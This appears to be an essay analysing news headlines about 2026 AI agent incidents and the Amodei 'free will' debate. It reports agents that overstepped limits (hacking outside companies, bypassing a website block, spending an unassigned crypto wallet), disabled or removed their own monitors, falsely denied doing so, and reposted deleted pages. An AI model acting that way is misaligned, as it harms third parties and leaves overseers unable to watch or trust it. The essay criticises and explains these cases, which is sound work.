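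"Breakout" describes the OpenAI incident much better than those at Anthropic and Meta, because OpenAI's models had to defeat their isolation. Anthropic drew this distinction in July, and Meta said that its own incident involved no "sandbox escape". Both companies benefit from the distinction, but it seems real. A model that didn't have to defeat any isolation may still break into other people's systems.

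As the headline spread, it also lost the words that limited the claim to Google, as in Senjo's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) and The News International's *Google’s Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known AI breakout* (2026). The shorter version is false because OpenAI had disclosed its case two months earlier, and Anthropic's earliest incident took place in January, four months before Google's.

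Google's use of "thought" and "realised" also needs checking. Anthropic made the same kind of claim in July and had to qualify it in September. Google may be right about Gemini, but the model's own account of its reasoning wouldn't be enough to show that.

### "Rogue"

OpenAI published six more reports of misbehaving agents in September. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* took its adjectives from the company. Fried and Sabin (2026) were just as restrained in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, but Forlini (2026) was less so in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. The Daily Beast's *AI Goes Rogue in Terrifying New Incident* was the most dramatic headline. Both "concerning" and "terrifying" describe how an observer feels but leave out what the agent did.

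"Rogue" at least describes the agent, but it has two different associations. A rogue elephant has left the herd and attacks people, while a rogue trader is an employee who makes trades the bank never authorised, often hoping to make money for it.

The rogue trader is the better comparison for the cases in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), which brought OpenAI's total to 19. In one, a government website blocked a model's request for data, and the model got around the block and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed records. Its written reasoning included repeated questions about whether this was ethical. In another, a model needed to make a payment to complete its task and used a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Both models exceeded their authority to finish an assigned job, and neither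 seems to have had a separate aim of its own. Such conduct can still do serious harm, and rogue traders have ruined banks this way.

Forlini's article is more precise than its headline. She defines misalignment as a model failing to follow instructions, or taking actions that its developer didn't authorise and wouldn't have wanted. The first part is too broad, since it would include a model that fails to write exactly 100 words because it can't count. The second part describes the incidents well, and "unauthorised" would have been more accurate in the headline than "rogue".

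The choice of word can also affect who hears about an incident. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said it used to treat misalignment "largely as a research question", to be covered in research publications. It changed its approach after misalignment began to have new kinds of real-world effects. If the company had called the same events "security" incidents, it might have told outsiders sooner.

### "Benign" over-persistence

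On 20 October, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents had interfered with the systems that monitor them. In the first, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched the company's chat, and it applied this instruction to the alerts. In the second, an agent removed a monitor from a program so that the program would match the code the agent was copying, then told the user that it hadn't.

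OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence. The term makes the behavior sound like working too hard, and it doesn't describe these cases very well, because neither agent seems to have been struggling against an obstacle. They treated routine instructions as permission for something nobody had asked for. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, uses a better phrase, "overzealous instruction-following". It adds that OpenAI hasn't determined whether this or a tendency to evade monitoring was responsible. "Over-persistence" suits the hospital records case better, since that model kept going after a refusal.

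"Benign" can mean that the motive was innocent or that the result was harmless. OpenAI says it has no "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour, so the motive is still uncertain. As for the result, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't consider these its most severe incidents. But if an agent has switched off its monitor, people are less likely to notice its next mistake.

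An innocent motive may not be reassuring. Commenting on an earlier OpenAI disclosure, Mowshowitz described a model getting round its restrictions to complete its task as "the most classic alignment failure of all". Wiener's warnings about machines didn't assume malice either. On this view, over-persistence is the danger that researchers have warned about for decades, so offering it as the harmless explanation is odd.

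Some of the press went too far in the other direction. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* ends "and then lied about it", although only one of the two agents made a false denial. A lie also requires knowing that the statement is false. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, so the denial could have been a lie, but it could also have been a mistake, since LLMs sometimes write inaccurate summaries of their own work. OpenAI's phrase "falsely claimed" doesn't imply that the agent knew. "Guardrails" is also wrong, because a guardrail prevents an action, while a monitor mainly observes it.

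### Who did it?

The main objection to sentences like "Gemini hacked three companies", which make the AI the subject, is that they leave out the people responsible. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar calls the Hugging Face breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story". In the Anthropic incidents, people left an internet connection open, wrote prompts that didn't tell the model which systems were off limits, and failed to notice the attacks for months. Training may also be to blame. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thinks OpenAI's automated graders probably rewarded successful cheating.

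Sentences about a misconfiguration have the opposite problem of leaving out what the model did, such as guessing passwords. When Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an account, it looked for money to pay for one, which the developers had never told it to do. The newer models did harm less often in the same simulated situation, so the situation can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

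One of Anthropic's experiments supports both sides. Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, and 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. The people who wrote the original prompt therefore left out a sentence that would have helped a great deal, but the model also became less likely to obey that sentence within a few steps.

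Some sentences describe an action without saying who or what did it. SiliconANGLE reports that when a wiki moderator began deleting pages that OpenAI's agents had written, "backup pages went up in response". The agents presumably put them up, which is the most worrying fact in the story, but the wording makes it sound as if the pages appeared on their own.

A sentence can easily name both the people and the system. In *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, Kerns (2026) writes of the Google case that a testing firm "allowed the AI onto the web, where it hacked three other companies". Adding "accidentally" before "allowed" would improve this, since "allowed" sounds like permission. The headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* also names both, adding that Google "kept it quiet for months". "For months" may be unfair, because the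 hacks took place in May but Irregular says it notified the companies in late July, so Google may have known for less than two months.

An alternative to the "breakout" headline, also 11 words long, is "Google's Gemini hacked three companies after testers left internet access open". Hou and colleagues found that the wording of a single article had little effect, so this headline probably wouldn't change many readers' views about who is responsible when AI causes harm, but it would give them the facts they need to form a view.

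### "Surrendering" decisions to AI

In November the argument moved from what agents had done without permission to what people should let AI decide. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that many people at Anthropic think humans should let superintelligent AI have "some decision-making power". Her Axios article's main headline referred to "surrendering human free will".

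Decision-making power and free will are very different things to give up. People hand over some decision-making power whenever they let a lift choose the order of the floors. Free will is the capacity to choose at all, and it isn't clear how a society could hand that to a machine. Mills says critics see a slippery slope from one to the other, but the headline mentions only the loss of free will. "Surrender" also suggests a defeat that can't be undone, whereas someone who delegates a decision can normally take it back. The real question is whether people could take decisions back from a superintelligent AI, and using the word "surrender" assumes that they couldn't.

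Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a particular task. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling the first "a terrible idea" and his view of the second "mixed". His examples of tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish.

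This distinction is more useful than the headline, and it explains some of Amodei's earlier remarks, such as his prediction that people will want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI. It doesn't explain as well a passage in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" about an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans. That sounds like governing, though he presented it as one possible future and said the system could be derived from human values. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply didn't address his previous remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

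The boundary is also hard to draw. Allocating hospital beds is a task an AI system could be given, but it includes deciding who gets treated first. If every hospital in the country used the same system, it would be setting health policy that nobody had voted for. Castro cites a similar fear from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, that people will stop understanding the systems that run finance and politics, even if no government formally hands over power.

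Amodei distinguishes between AI that performs tasks and AI that governs. The incidents earlier in the year all involved tasks, including one in which a model treated somebody else's money as free to use. Keeping AI out of government therefore wouldn't be enough to prevent such incidents, and Amodei accepts that some tasks may need limits too, particularly building the next generation of AI.

Amodei accuses rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without changing their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He has a point, because the stated positions are hard to tell apart. Altman has also called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", and his company sells agents too. The word "agency" may also confuse readers, because in the slogan it means people's control over their own lives, as it did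 for Bandura, whereas an "agent" is now usually a product that makes decisions for them.

### What a glossary reader would have misunderstood

Someone who knew these words only from CNET's glossary would have misread much of the coverage.

| In the news | What the glossary would suggest | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents broke into a company | Criminals had hijacked the agents | Nobody had hijacked them. They were attempting a task that their developer had set |
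| Claude's behaviour was "misaligned" | The model needed some tweaking | It attacked real organisations, and Anthropic could not find a single root cause |
| OpenAI's agents "went rogue" | A superintelligence had turned hostile to humans | The agents exceeded their authority to finish ordinary work |
| Claude was "reckless" | Somebody was making the mistake of treating software as human | The word summarised how the model behaved in experiments |

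The second mistake is the most serious because it makes attacks on real organisations sound like a routine fault. Using Michigan's definition of alignment, which is based on comparing behaviour with intentions, would have prevented it.

Short explanations inside news stories can mislead too. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (Kitson, 2026) describes agents as programs that carry out tasks "without human involvement". But in the cases it reports, one agent switched off the alerts because of an instruction it had received, and the other gave its false denial to a human programmer working with it.
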